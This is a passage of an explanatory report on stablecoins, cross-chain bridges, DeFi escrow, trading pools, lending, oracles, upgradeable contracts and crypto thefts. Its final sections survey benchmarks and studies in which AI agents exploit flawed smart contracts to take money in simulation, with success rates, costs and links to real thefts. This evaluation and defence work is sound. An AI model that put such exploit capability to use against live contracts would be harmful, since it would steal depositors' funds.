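Collateral protects DAI against losses but doesn't hold its price at exactly one dollar. When demand rose in 2020, too few people wanted to borrow DAI, and its price went above a dollar. MakerDAO responded with a pool that swaps USDC for DAI, one for one, in either direction. Such a swap takes about one block, compared with days for redemption through a bank, according to Chainscore Labs' *The cost of friction in hybrid stablecoin redemption mechanisms*. Anyone can trade through the pool to close a price gap, without an account at an issuer.

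The pool also exposed DAI to trouble at Circle's bank. When USDC fell in March 2023, holders could still swap it for DAI at the old rate, so the pool filled with USDC and DAI fell too, to around 90 cents.

MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in 2024 and introduced USDS as DAI's successor. Holders can exchange the two one for one. The same collateral backs both, so USDS still depends on USDC and, through it, on Circle's banks. It also depends on companies that hold conventional investments for the project, on oracles that report the price of the collateral, and on the holders of Sky's voting token, who can change the rules.

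Stablecoins without collateral have done worse. TerraUSD relied on a promise that holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna. When holders lost confidence in May 2022, the swaps created so much new Luna that its price collapsed, and TerraUSD became nearly worthless.

### The same coin on two blockchains

USDC on Ethereum and USDC on Solana are recorded by separate contracts on separate ledgers, and neither contract can read or change the other. An agent with 100 USDC on Ethereum can't directly pay a seller who accepts it only on Solana. BIS concludes that each version "effectively behaves as a distinct asset". That is true for payments, but Circle redeems either version for one dollar, so a Circle Mint customer can deposit USDC on one blockchain and withdraw it on another.

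Everyone else needs a bridge, a service that moves value between blockchains. In the simplest design, the user sends 100 USDC to the bridge's contract on the first blockchain, and the contract locks them up. The bridge then issues 100 tokens, called bridged USDC, on the second blockchain, each a claim on one locked USDC. If a thief takes 6 million of 10 million locked USDC, each claim has only 40 cents behind it. Circle's promise covers the locked USDC but not the claims. Its terms for bridged USDC state that it does not endorse any particular bridge, although it does convert some bridged USDC for Mint customers.

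Circle's own Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol (CCTP) works without a lock:

1. The program calls a contract on the first blockchain, which destroys 100 USDC and records where the money should go.
2. Circle's servers see this and sign a message confirming it.
3. The program, or anyone else, submits the message to a contract on the second blockchain, which creates 100 USDC for the recipient.

The program doesn't need a bank or an account at Circle, but it or someone else must pay gas on both blockchains. There is no pool of locked tokens to steal. The transfer relies on Circle's signature, and if Circle's servers stop after the first step, the money is on neither blockchain until they resume. USDC holders already trust Circle to redeem the token, so relying on its signature adds less risk than trusting an unrelated bridge. CCTP doesn't reach every network. An anonymous post on longform.social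 counts at least 17 blockchains with CCTP and at least 28 on which Circle issues USDC.

### Are stablecoins money?

BIS argues that stablecoins resemble shares in an exchange-traded fund (ETF) more than money. An ETF holds a basket of securities, and investors trade its shares on a stock exchange. Only certain large firms can exchange shares for the underlying securities, and their trading keeps the share price close to the value of the basket. Circle's Mint customers keep USDC close to a dollar in the same way. In *Stablecoins*, a speech at the Bank of Japan, BIS general manager Hernández de Cos (2026) blames restrictions on redemption at Circle and Tether for their stablecoins' frequent deviations from a dollar.

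BIS argues that people must be able to accept money at face value without question. Someone who expects 1,000 yen doesn't check which Japanese bank the payment comes from, because banks settle with each other in central bank money. BIS concedes that stablecoins usually trade close to a dollar, but worries that small discounts can widen suddenly, as they did with the notes of private American banks in the 19th century. Merchants tolerated minor differences in value between these notes until a shock, and then refused the unfamiliar ones.

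The BIS also objects that the supply of stablecoins is inflexible. Circle must receive a dollar before it issues a token, whereas a bank can create a deposit by making a loan and can borrow from the central bank if too many customers withdraw at once.

Circle's terms are only a partial answer to this. Circle commits to redeem each USDC for one dollar, less any fees, and disclaims responsibility for the price anywhere else, and an ETF manager could make much the same commitment. Its reserves are a better argument, since Circle holds a dollar of mostly short-term assets for every token, while a bank lends out much of its customers' money. Hernández de Cos accepts that institutions that hold only safe, liquid assets are generally thought more resistant to runs. BIS also notes that bank deposits above the insurance limit may not hold their face value unless a government steps in. Circle's $3.3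 billion at Silicon Valley Bank was such a deposit, and the government decision that rescued the bank's customers also restored the price of USDC.

The objection still matters for software that accepts payments. In March 2023, a seller whose program counted every USDC as a dollar would have sold $100 of goods for tokens that cost the buyer as little as $87. To avoid this, the program has to check the market price of USDC and stop selling or charge more when it drops. BIS thinks money should make such checks unnecessary.

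Access to a central bank would narrow the gap. The Bank of England has proposed that issuers of widely used sterling stablecoins keep at least 40% of their reserves on deposit with it, and is considering offering them emergency loans. US issuers have no routine access to such loans.

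## Smart contracts and decentralized finance: agreements that execute themselves

The USDC contract mainly keeps a list of balances and updates it on instruction. Other smart contracts hold tokens for parties who don't trust each other and pay them out according to rules in the code. Developers have built escrow services, exchanges and lenders this way. The financial ones are usually called decentralized finance, or DeFi. A program can use most of them with only an address and some tokens, because their code does not check the caller's identity.

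### Deploying and calling a contract

A developer writes a contract in a language such as Solidity, compiles it into simple instructions that Ethereum's computers can run, and sends these in a transaction with no recipient. The network derives an address for the contract from the sender's address and nonce, and stores the code there. The contract has a balance like any other account, plus storage for its own records. It has no private key, so only its code can move what it holds.

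To use the contract, a program sends a transaction to that address. The first four bytes of the transaction's data identify one of the contract's functions, and the rest contains the inputs. The data for a USDC payment, for example, consists of the identifier for "transfer", the recipient's address and the amount, 68 bytes in all. Each computer that follows the chain runs the function on its own copy of the ledger, and all of them must get the same result. The function can call other contracts, which can call others. If a step fails and the code doesn't handle the failure, the network undoes the whole transaction. A swap of one token for another therefore can't end with only one side paid.

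The caller pays for all the gas a transaction uses, including the gas used by other contracts. The developer pays once to deploy the contract and has no hosting bill afterwards. Storage is expensive, since writing a new 32-byte entry takes about 22,100 gas, or 2.6 cents at April 2026 prices, so a megabyte would cost about $850. Contracts therefore usually store only a hash of a document, which is enough to prove later that nobody has altered the document.

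A smart contract can't start running on its own, although people often describe smart contracts as agreements that execute themselves. If a loan falls due at noon, nothing happens until someone sends a transaction that calls the right function. DeFi services either reward outsiders for sending such transactions or rely on a party who benefits from the result to send them.

### An escrow between two programs

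Suppose one agent needs a manual in Spanish and another offers to translate it for 40 USDC. If the client pays first, the translator may not deliver, and if the translator works first, the client may not pay. An escrow contract can hold the money while the translator works. The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow for agents. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, which is the address authorized to accept or reject the work.

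1. The client creates the job on the ledger, with a description, the evaluator's address and a deadline, say Friday at noon.
2. Client and provider agree on the price, and the client calls the function that moves 40 USDC into the contract. The client repeats the price in this call, which fails if the provider has changed it in the meantime.
3. The provider sends the translation over the internet and submits a hash of the file to the contract.
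4. The evaluator checks the file and calls either "complete", which pays the provider, or "reject", which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by Friday noon, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

Once the money is in the contract, the client can't withdraw it before the deadline, so the provider can start work knowing that the 40 USDC is there. The evaluator can't take the money either, but alone decides which of the two gets it. The standard allows the client to be the evaluator, so a dishonest client could keep the translation and reject the job to get the money back.

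The deadline also favors the client. If the evaluator goes offline after the provider has delivered, the client gets both the translation and the refund. If the contract instead paid the provider at the deadline, an evaluator who failed to act could leave the client paying for nothing.

Clients can also attach a "hook", an extra contract that runs before and after most steps and can block them. Hooks can add conditions such as an identity check, but a client could also use one to let the provider submit work and then block "complete" until the deadline has passed. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to use audited hooks, and providers have at least as much reason to inspect them before starting.

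A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum objects that a wrong or dishonest rejection is final. In the developer's own design, AgentBond, three reviewers examine disputed work and decide by majority. This makes bribery more expensive, but someone has to choose and pay the reviewers. CryptoSlate lists cryptographic proofs and protected hardware as possible ways to back up an evaluator's judgment, but says none is yet a settled standard.

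The problem disappears when checking the work takes little computation. If the job is to find two factors of a large number, a smart contract can act as the evaluator by multiplying the submitted factors and comparing the result with the original number, but no such test exists for the quality of a translation.

### Trading with a pool

A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. An automated market maker, the typical DeFi exchange, is a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. In the simplest version, the amounts *x* and *y* of the two tokens must have the same product after each trade as before:

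x × y = k

Take a pool of 100 ether and 200,000 USDC. The starting price is 200,000 / 100 = 2,000 USDC per ether, and *k* is 20,000,000. A buyer pays in 10,000 USDC, which raises *y* to 210,000. The pool must then contain

20,000,000 / 210,000 = 95.24 ether

so the buyer receives the other 4.76. That is an average of 2,100 USDC each, 5% above the starting price. With a fee of 0.3%, a common rate, the buyer would get 4.75 ether at an average of 2,106.

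For a payment of Δy, the average price is (y + Δy) / x, which exceeds the starting price of y / x by a fraction Δy / y. Here that markup is 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%. In a pool a hundred times as large, it would be only 0.05% for the same purchase. An agent can calculate the markup before it trades, because the balances are on the ledger.

After the trade, the pool's price is 210,000 / 95.24 = 2,205 USDC. If ether still costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere, a trader can buy 4.76 ether there for 9,524 USDC, sell it to the pool for 10,000 USDC and keep 476 USDC before fees. This trade returns the pool to its starting price. Traders correct the price whenever doing so is profitable, so nobody has to update it by hand.

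Others may see the agent's order before it reaches the ledger. Another trader can then buy first, let the agent's purchase push the price higher, and sell. The agent can limit its loss by setting the minimum it will accept, such as 4.7 ether. The contract must cancel the trade if the agent would receive less.

Liquidity providers supply the pool with both tokens and share the fees. Before fees, they have less than if they had kept their tokens whenever the price differs from what it was when they deposited. If ether falls to $1,500, traders sell ether to the pool until it holds 115.47 ether and 173,205 USDC, worth $346,410. The original 100 ether and 200,000 USDC would be worth $350,000, so the providers need $3,590 in fees to make up the difference.

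Pools for two dollar tokens usually follow a different formula that keeps the price near one dollar, which makes large trades cheap. But if one token starts to fail, the pool keeps buying it at nearly full price until the sound token has almost run out. Li and Xu (2026) calculate the loss in *When the Peg Breaks*. If one token falls to 50 cents, a simple pool loses 1 − √0.5, or 29%, of its value, while a pool that concentrates all its trading at one dollar loses 50%.

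### Borrowing against collateral

A bank judges a borrower partly from information that is hard to put into numbers. A smart contract can't evaluate such information, as *Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) points out, so DeFi lenders demand collateral instead. Aave, a large DeFi lending service, measures the safety of a loan with a "health factor":

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

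The threshold is a percentage that depends on the collateral. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether at $2,000 each, the threshold is 80%, and the loan is 12,000 USDC. The health factor is 20,000 × 0.8 / 12,000 = 1.33. Below 1, other people can repay part of the debt and take collateral in return, which is known as liquidation. The price at which this becomes possible is

12,000 / (10 × 0.8) = $1,500

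so the loan is safe until ether has fallen by 25%.

Aave's *Health Factor* describes how the loan is then liquidated. Anyone may repay debt on the loan in exchange for collateral worth slightly more, so in practice bots compete to do it first. If the health factor is still above 0.95, a liquidator can repay up to half the debt on a loan of this size. Suppose ether drops to $1,490 and the liquidator's bonus is 5%. A bot repays 6,000 USDC and receives about 4.23 ether, worth $6,300, so the liquidation costs the borrower $300. The borrower keeps the 12,000 USDC and the remaining 5.77 ether, still owes 6,000 USDC, and has a health factor of 1.15.

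Aave has processed nearly 295,000 liquidations worth over $3.3 billion, according to Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine*. V4 limits each liquidation to the amount needed to return the loan to a target health factor. With a target of 1.05 and the same 5% bonus, the bot in the example would repay only 3,238 USDC, and the borrower would lose $162. The bonus now grows with the loan's risk, so that bots liquidate the riskiest loans first.

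The arrangement protects lenders as long as someone acts in time. With ether at $1,260, the collateral in the example only just covers the debt plus a 5% bonus. If ether falls below that price before a bot gets its transaction onto the ledger, liquidating the whole loan would use up all the collateral and leave part of the debt unpaid. The people who deposited the USDC bear that loss.

Interest can also trigger a liquidation. At 5% a year, the debt grows to 12,600 USDC after 12 months and the liquidation price rises to $1,575. An agent that borrows has to monitor the loan or keep it small enough to leave a wide margin. Rates can also change suddenly, because they rise with the share of deposits on loan. When all deposits are on loan, depositors can't withdraw. Li and Xu calculate that on Morpho, another lending service, the rate then climbs to 800% a year, at which debt doubles about every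 month.

These loans are useful to someone who wants dollars but doesn't want to sell ether. As with DAI, an agent without assets can't get one.

### Flash loans

A flash loan requires no collateral, because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The borrower's code receives the tokens, uses them and returns them with a fee. If it doesn't repay, the network undoes the whole transaction, including the loan, and the borrower loses only the gas. In the pool example, a trader without any USDC could borrow 9,524, buy 4.76 ether at 2,000 on another exchange contract, sell it to the pool for 10,000 and repay the loan. At the 0.05% fee that *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) gives for Aave, the loan costs under 5 USDC and the trader keeps 471, before exchange fees and gas. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) lists other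 uses, such as replacing the collateral behind a loan without first paying it off. Aave and similar platforms handled $12.3 billion of flash loans in 2023, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), and attackers used some of that money against badly designed contracts. A flash loan can't pay for a server, because the borrower must return the money before the transaction ends.

### Facts from outside the ledger

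A contract can't look up a price on a website because the site might give different answers to different computers, which would then disagree about the result of the transaction. An oracle avoids this by writing the price onto the ledger, where every computer reads the same number. Aave takes its prices from Chainlink, a network of computers that report market data. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) explains that any Chainlink update can push loans below a health factor of 1, so liquidation bots watch for these updates.

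The number on the ledger may still be wrong. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. For ether's price, an oracle can take the median of quotes from many exchanges, so a single false quote has little effect. Few other facts have so many independent sources. A contract that depends on whether a warehouse burned down may have to rely on one insurer's statement.

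Some lending markets value every stablecoin at a dollar instead of using price reports. This spares healthy borrowers from liquidation during a brief dip. In March 2023, for instance, a market that used price reports could have liquidated a borrower's USDC at 87 cents, two days before the price recovered. But a coin may never recover. Suppose a token falls to 50 cents in a market that still values it at a dollar and lends up to 80% of the value of collateral. Anyone can buy 1,000 tokens for $500, borrow 800 USDC against them and never repay. The borrower gains $300, and the depositors are left with tokens worth $500 in place of their $800.

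Li and Xu found 15 cases between August 2023 and August 2026 in which lending markets valued a falling coin above its market price. Losses totaled $686.8 million, and 66% of that fell on lenders who had never held the coin. In the most costly case, the collapse of a token named xUSD in November 2025, depositors lost $229.3 million in lending markets that had followed their pricing rules exactly.

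An agent can at least estimate this risk before it deposits money, because the pricing rules, limits and balances are public. Li and Xu calculate that lenders could lose up to $1.05 billion if wstETH, a token that represents ether locked up with validators, fell to half its normal value.

### Goods, services and the duty to deliver

If two programs exchange tokens, a contract can guarantee both sides of the deal by making both transfers in one transaction. If one of them is buying a laptop, the contract can hold the buyer's money until an oracle reports that a courier has delivered the parcel, but it can't guarantee that the laptop is inside, because the courier's record doesn't show what the parcel contains.

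Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that smart contracts effectively guarantee payment for successfully delivered goods or services. That is accurate as far as payment goes, but someone or something has to report to the contract that the delivery succeeded, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that report.

Sellers can offer some assurance by locking up a deposit of their own. If the laptop costs $1,000 and the seller would lose $1,500 for cheating, the seller does better by delivering honestly. But an evaluator again has to decide who forfeits the money, and a dishonest buyer could make a false complaint. Sellers must also be able to afford to leave $1,500 idle for each order. If the deposit is too small or the evaluator decides wrongly, the buyer has to go to court, which requires a seller with a legal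 name and a physical address.

### Lending without collateral

A bank can make unsecured loans because it knows who owes the money. It can sue, claim part of the borrower's wages or report the default to a credit bureau. A lender can't sue a blockchain address or claim its wages. Whoever controls the address can abandon it and create another for free, so a bad repayment record is no punishment. An anonymous borrower has reason to repay only if keeping the address in good standing is worth more than the loan.

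Crypto companies made large unsecured loans to trading firms before 2022. Colebrander writes in *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto* that the business nearly vanished after that year's collapses and that new services are now rebuilding it. These services generally rely on trust established outside the blockchain. *zLend* (2026) gives the example of Maple Finance, where professional managers investigate each borrower, negotiate the terms and put up some of their own money to absorb the first losses. People decide who gets a loan, and the payments run through smart contracts.

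Divine Research has tried lending very small amounts to individuals. Its borrowers identify themselves with World ID, which scans a person's iris so that nobody can register twice. This makes it hard for a borrower who defaults to come back under a new address. Oramas (2025), in *Divine Research Issues 30,000 Unbacked Crypto Loans Using Sam Altman’s World ID*, reports 30,000 loans in USDC in roughly the first eight months, at interest rates of 20% to 30%. About 40% of first-time borrowers failed to repay.

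At 25% interest, $100 lent to first-time borrowers returns 60% of $125, or $75. The lender would lose money if more than 20% of borrowers defaulted. Divine therefore needs repeat customers who are much more reliable, though it also hopes to recover some of its losses from the free tokens that World ID users receive. Credit limits start small and rise to $1,000 for people who repay on time, so that those who intend to cheat do so while their loans are small.

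Divine has since issued more than 175,000 loans to over 100,000 borrowers, according to Blockworks' *Divine raises $6.6M to expand Credit lending protocol*. Since each borrower has one first loan, more than half of the loans were first loans, which have the 40% default rate. The growth shows strong demand but is weak evidence that the lending pays for itself.

An AI agent has no iris to scan, so it could borrow from Divine only under a human's identity. Other proposals have similar problems. *Decentralized Finance* (2023) describes oracles that could prove a borrower's credit score exceeds some level without revealing the score, but a credit bureau would first need a file on the borrower. *zLend* proposes judging borrowers by the history of their balances on the ledger, including the largest drop from a previous peak. An agent with years of steady income might score well by this method, but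 so might an owner who had spent those years sending money back and forth between two of their own addresses.

### Can anyone change the code?

Marino and Juels write that even a contract's creator can't alter its code after it is deployed. This is nearly always true of a single contract, but a developer can split a service between a proxy, which holds the money and the records, and a logic contract, which contains the rules. The proxy stores the logic contract's address and runs the code at that address. To change the rules, an administrator deploys a new logic contract and replaces the stored address.

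Users see the same address and balances, but different code now controls the money. If the translation escrow worked this way, its administrator could switch to a version that sent every deposit to the administrator. Developers usually have legitimate reasons for changing the code. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) attributes the practice to unforeseen vulnerabilities and the wish to add features.

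*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) searched the histories of Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar network, up to 2023. It found 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which 83,085 (10%) had changed their code at least once. This average is misleading for assessing a particular service. Among Ethereum contracts that follow the main technical standard for proxies, 55% had changed. Many contracts also change together, because projects such as wallets often run thousands of proxies on the same logic contract.

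These changes are hard for users to notice. Wang and colleagues report that the leading public websites for inspecting contracts on the two networks failed to recognize 64,273 (77%) of the 83,085. An agent that relies on such a site could easily conclude that a contract's code is permanent.

Not every proxy is upgradeable, though. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) examined a representative sample of 385 proxies and found that only 32% were built for upgrades. The others forward calls to a fixed logic contract, most likely because many small proxies that share one copy of the code are cheaper to deploy.

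### Administrators, councils and votes

Even a service that never changes its code may have an emergency switch. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies such emergency powers by who can use them and how much they affect. A few people with administrator keys can act within minutes, but a thief who gets enough of the keys has the same power. An appointed council, such as the guardians who can pause Aave, has a limited mandate. A vote of token holders has the broadest support but may come too late to stop a theft in progress.

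A pause also affects innocent users. If administrators freeze a lending market while ether is falling, a borrower may be unable to repay or add collateral, and may face liquidation as soon as the market reopens. Elem and Talmon's analysis of 705 attacks gives some reason to prefer narrow powers. Measures against single accounts or features contained the damage about as often as measures against a whole service or network, and were typically slightly faster. A survey that Elem and Talmon cite found that 16 of 166 blockchains themselves had active functions for freezing funds, and that another 19 could add them with minor changes.

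In many large DeFi services, the final authority is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), which examines 48 of the richest DAOs, describes the usual procedure. A token holder proposes a change, the others vote, and if the proposal passes, a governance contract carries it out.

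The votes are less widely spread than this suggests. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, used data from 2022 and 2023 to study Aave, MakerDAO, Uniswap and Ampleforth. In each, the top 100 addresses held over 80% of the voting tokens. Some of these addresses belonged to exchanges, which may have held the tokens for many customers, so the true concentration could be lower. Most of the leading voters were delegates who voted on behalf of other holders, and the researchers couldn't identify about a third of the leading voters.

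This procedure does not require voters to be human. But *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI agents' role in governance is still largely planned, although they have extended DeFi trading.

Votes can change the terms of existing loans. Born and colleagues found that the most common proposals concerned risk settings, which can include the liquidation threshold. If holders cut the threshold in the earlier example from 80% to 75%, the borrower's liquidation price would rise from $1,500 to $1,600, even if the price of ether and the size of the debt stayed the same. Many services wait a day or more before putting a vote into effect, which gives an agent that checks daily a chance to repay or withdraw.

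Some contracts have no administrator who can replace their code. The pools in the second version of Uniswap, an exchange that uses the formula x × y = k, have no upgrade function, so the formula an agent checks today will still apply next year. If someone finds a bug in these pools, nobody can fix it, and liquidity providers can protect themselves only by withdrawing their tokens before an attacker takes them.

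## Errors, thefts and flaws when payments cannot be reversed

Crypto theft is easier to measure than most other crimes because the ledger records the amount and time. Published totals still differ because firms count different incidents and price the tokens at different times.

Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, counted $3.41 billion in thefts from January to early December 2025, compared with $3.38 billion in 2024, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). A single theft from the exchange Bybit made up $1.5 billion of the 2025 total. Catenaa's *Crypto Hacks Total $3.4B in 2025 as Wallet Attacks Surge* (2025) reports that thieves took another $713 million from individuals' own wallets in 158,000 incidents, an average of about $4,500 each.

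The total for 2026 is much higher, mainly because thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), an AI-written article with a human editor, reports that Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for crypto projects, counted $8.84 billion in 377 incidents through November. Three weeks earlier, Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026) gave a total of $7.5 billion. The two totals probably rest on different methods, since the audit company CertiK recorded only $268 million for all of November, too little for new thefts to explain the gap.

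Most of the money goes to thieves who get hold of keys or break into the systems that control them. The table combines Immunefi's count with one by CertiK and two by TRM Labs, another tracing company. CertiK's count comes from Rivas (2026), *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*. TRM's come from Batycka (2025), *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits*, and TRM Labs (2026), *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*.

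| Period | Count | Total | Keys, wallets and company systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | TRM Labs | $2.1 billion, later revised to $2.3 billion | over 80% |
| First half of 2026 | TRM Labs | $972 million | about 76% |
| January to November 2026 | Immunefi | $8.84 billion | about 83% |
| November 2026 | CertiK | $268 million | about 77% |

None of these counts has a separate category for bridges or for deception of staff. Both overlap with stolen keys. For example, thieves often get a key by deceiving someone who has access to it.

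Contract flaws cause more thefts than breaches of keys and company systems do, but smaller losses. TRM Labs counted 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, of which 125 came from contract flaws and about 15% from such breaches. The median loss was $219,000, but a few large thefts raised the mean to $4.7 million. According to Unchained (2026), the security company Blockaid found a similar pattern across 212 incidents, with the four largest making up 64% of the losses.

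The shares for keys and company systems are more informative about exchanges than about a program that keeps its own key. If Immunefi counted Binance at $6.3 billion, the rest totals about $2.5 billion, and keys and company systems account for about $1 billion of that, or 39%.

### Four large thefts

Deutscher (2026), in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*, reports that the thieves compromised the laptop of a Binance engineer and later bypassed the exchange's approval process for outgoing payments. TRM Labs has "high confidence" that they were TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, according to Matthews (2026), in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*. Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover customers' losses, but it also suspended withdrawals. They resumed four weeks later, on 27 November, according to Cabral (2026),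 in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*. An agent that kept its working balance at Binance would not have lost the money, but it could not have used it to pay a bill for most of November.

At Bybit, in February 2025, the thieves deceived the employees who approved payments. Bybit kept a large amount of ether at an address that required signatures from several of them. The attackers had tampered with the wallet software, so the employees saw a routine transfer while they signed away control of the address. Every signature was genuine, so requiring several didn't help. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group. Fortune (2025) describes other deception that year, including by North Koreans who worked for crypto companies and used their access to prepare thefts.

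Balancer, a DeFi exchange, lost over $120 million in November 2025 because its code rounded some numbers in the wrong direction. An attacker used the error to withdraw other people's deposits without stealing a key or fooling an employee.

Thieves took about $600 million in March 2022 from the bridge of the Ronin network, which served a popular online game. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine keys, and the thieves obtained five. Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Bridges attract thieves because they hold the tokens behind every claim on the other blockchain. Smaller thefts from bridges are also frequent. White's *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* describes an attacker who created about 10 quadrillion of a game project's tokens through its bridge and sold them until the price was close to zero.

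### AI agents that exploit contracts

Smart contracts are well suited to testing AI's hacking ability. Their code is often public, researchers can harmlessly attack a copy of a blockchain, and the result can be measured in dollars.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test of whether AI agents can exploit smart contracts, in a project with Anthropic's fellowship and the research program MATS. The test uses 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets the contract's code, a copy of the blockchain from before the theft, and 60 minutes. An attempt succeeds if the agent finishes with at least 0.1 units more of the network's own currency than it started with. Each model gets eight attempts per contract.

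Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%. The models may have read about many of these thefts in training, so thefts that happened after a model's training data ended are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such cases, worth $3.7 million in simulation. But the dollar totals depend on very few contracts, and two made up 92% of the value in the recent cases.

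The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts that had no known flaw. Both agents found two flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract and $3,476 in all, which left a profit of $218. Anyone who also had to pay to set up the agents would have lost money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, an unrelated attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

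These results date from 2025, and newer models do better. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 flaws that had become public that year. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, against about $20 million for the next-best model. Twelve cases are a small sample. Each contract had also already been shown to be vulnerable, so the test measures how well a model exploits a flawed contract more than how often it would find one among thousands.

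OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released another test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It uses 117 flaws from 40 code audits, down from 120 at launch, and tests separately whether agents can find the flaws, repair them, or exploit them to take money in a simulation. At launch, the best scores were 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists a score of 71.0% for exploiting them with GPT-5.3-Codex, up from 33.3% with GPT-5 half a year earlier.

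OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits and so has an interest in the answer, reviewed part of the set and judged four of the supposedly serious flaws impossible to exploit. Two of them assumed arithmetic errors that the contract's programming language blocks automatically, or a second refund that the code refuses. It also noted that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training data ended.

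Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided that problem by collecting 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. Five agents then had six hours per case to carry out the theft in simulation, and none made a profit in 110 attempts.

Differences in set-up and cases may explain why that result looks hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' 65% success rate. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents information about each contract's holdings, a tool for planning trades, a large simulated balance and eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made agents gather the necessary data and tokens themselves, and the agents typically spent hours reading code without settling on a plan. Most likely, early-2026 models could exploit many flaws when a person had supplied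 the data, tools and funds, but struggled without that preparation.

That limit may already be out of date. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in browser software. In May 2026, Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case without special outside tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for the company's later model. Exploiting browser flaws takes some of the same skills as exploiting contract flaws, so the zero that Peng and colleagues measured in March is a poor guide to what agents can do in December.

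### Does defence or attack gain more?

The owner of a contract can run the same agents before putting any money into it. Scanning one contract costs about $1.22 at GPT-5's 2025 prices. An attacker searching blindly paid for 2,849 scans to find two flaws, or $1,738 per flaw. Peng and colleagues note that in EVMbench's experiments, hints from a person raised an agent's attack score from 65.2% to 95.7%. An owner can give an auditing agent similar help by supplying documentation and answering questions.

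A scan that finds no flaws is only weak evidence that a contract is safe, though. The best agent in Peng and colleagues' tests missed more than half of EVMbench's flaws, and these tests don't penalize false alarms, which take up human reviewers' time. Agents were reliable on familiar errors, such as a missing check on who may call a function, but did badly where several contracts interact, as they do in many DeFi services. Peng and colleagues recommend that agents review the code first and human auditors review it afterward.

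Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Immunefi's researchers, with help from AI, found 37 critical flaws in November 2026, according to Basis Desk. However, a finder can earn more by stealing the money than by reporting the flaw. Suppose a finder spends $1,738 on scans for each flaw and a project pays a bounty of 10% of the money at risk. An honest finder breaks even if the contract holds $17,380, while a thief breaks even at $1,738. When a contract holds an amount between the two, only thieves have a financial reason to look for flaws, unless the owner pays for the scan.

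Formal verification is stricter than either method. Engineers state a property, such as "the escrow never pays out more than it received", and use software to prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input. A proof can rule out whole classes of error that tests miss, but it covers only the properties the engineers thought to state. It does not protect against a stolen key or a false price from an oracle.

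Allen and colleagues describe tools for repairing flaws, which once filled in fixed templates and now use machine learning to choose among possible patches. *CyberChainBench* (2026) compared the three jobs on flaws from real attacks and found repair the hardest. The best model classified 56.4% of flaws correctly, but the best rate of working repairs was between 21% and 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of attacks but passed only 1.1% of the repair tests, because they also blocked ordinary users. By contrast, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of EVMbench's flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Repair may be harder in a live service with many callers than in code under review.

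Attacking with AI models is also cheap. In *CyberChainBench*, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on attacks at $0.37 per case, not far below Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 42.3% at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 and scored 20.2%. An attacker therefore doesn't need the most expensive model, or one whose maker watches for misuse.

Recent thefts on real networks are consistent with cheaper attacks but don't prove that AI caused them. TRM Labs counted 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and attributes the rise to the growing number of contracts to attack. It also thinks that the groups behind two thefts that April, together worth almost $600 million, used AI to select targets and design their attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026).

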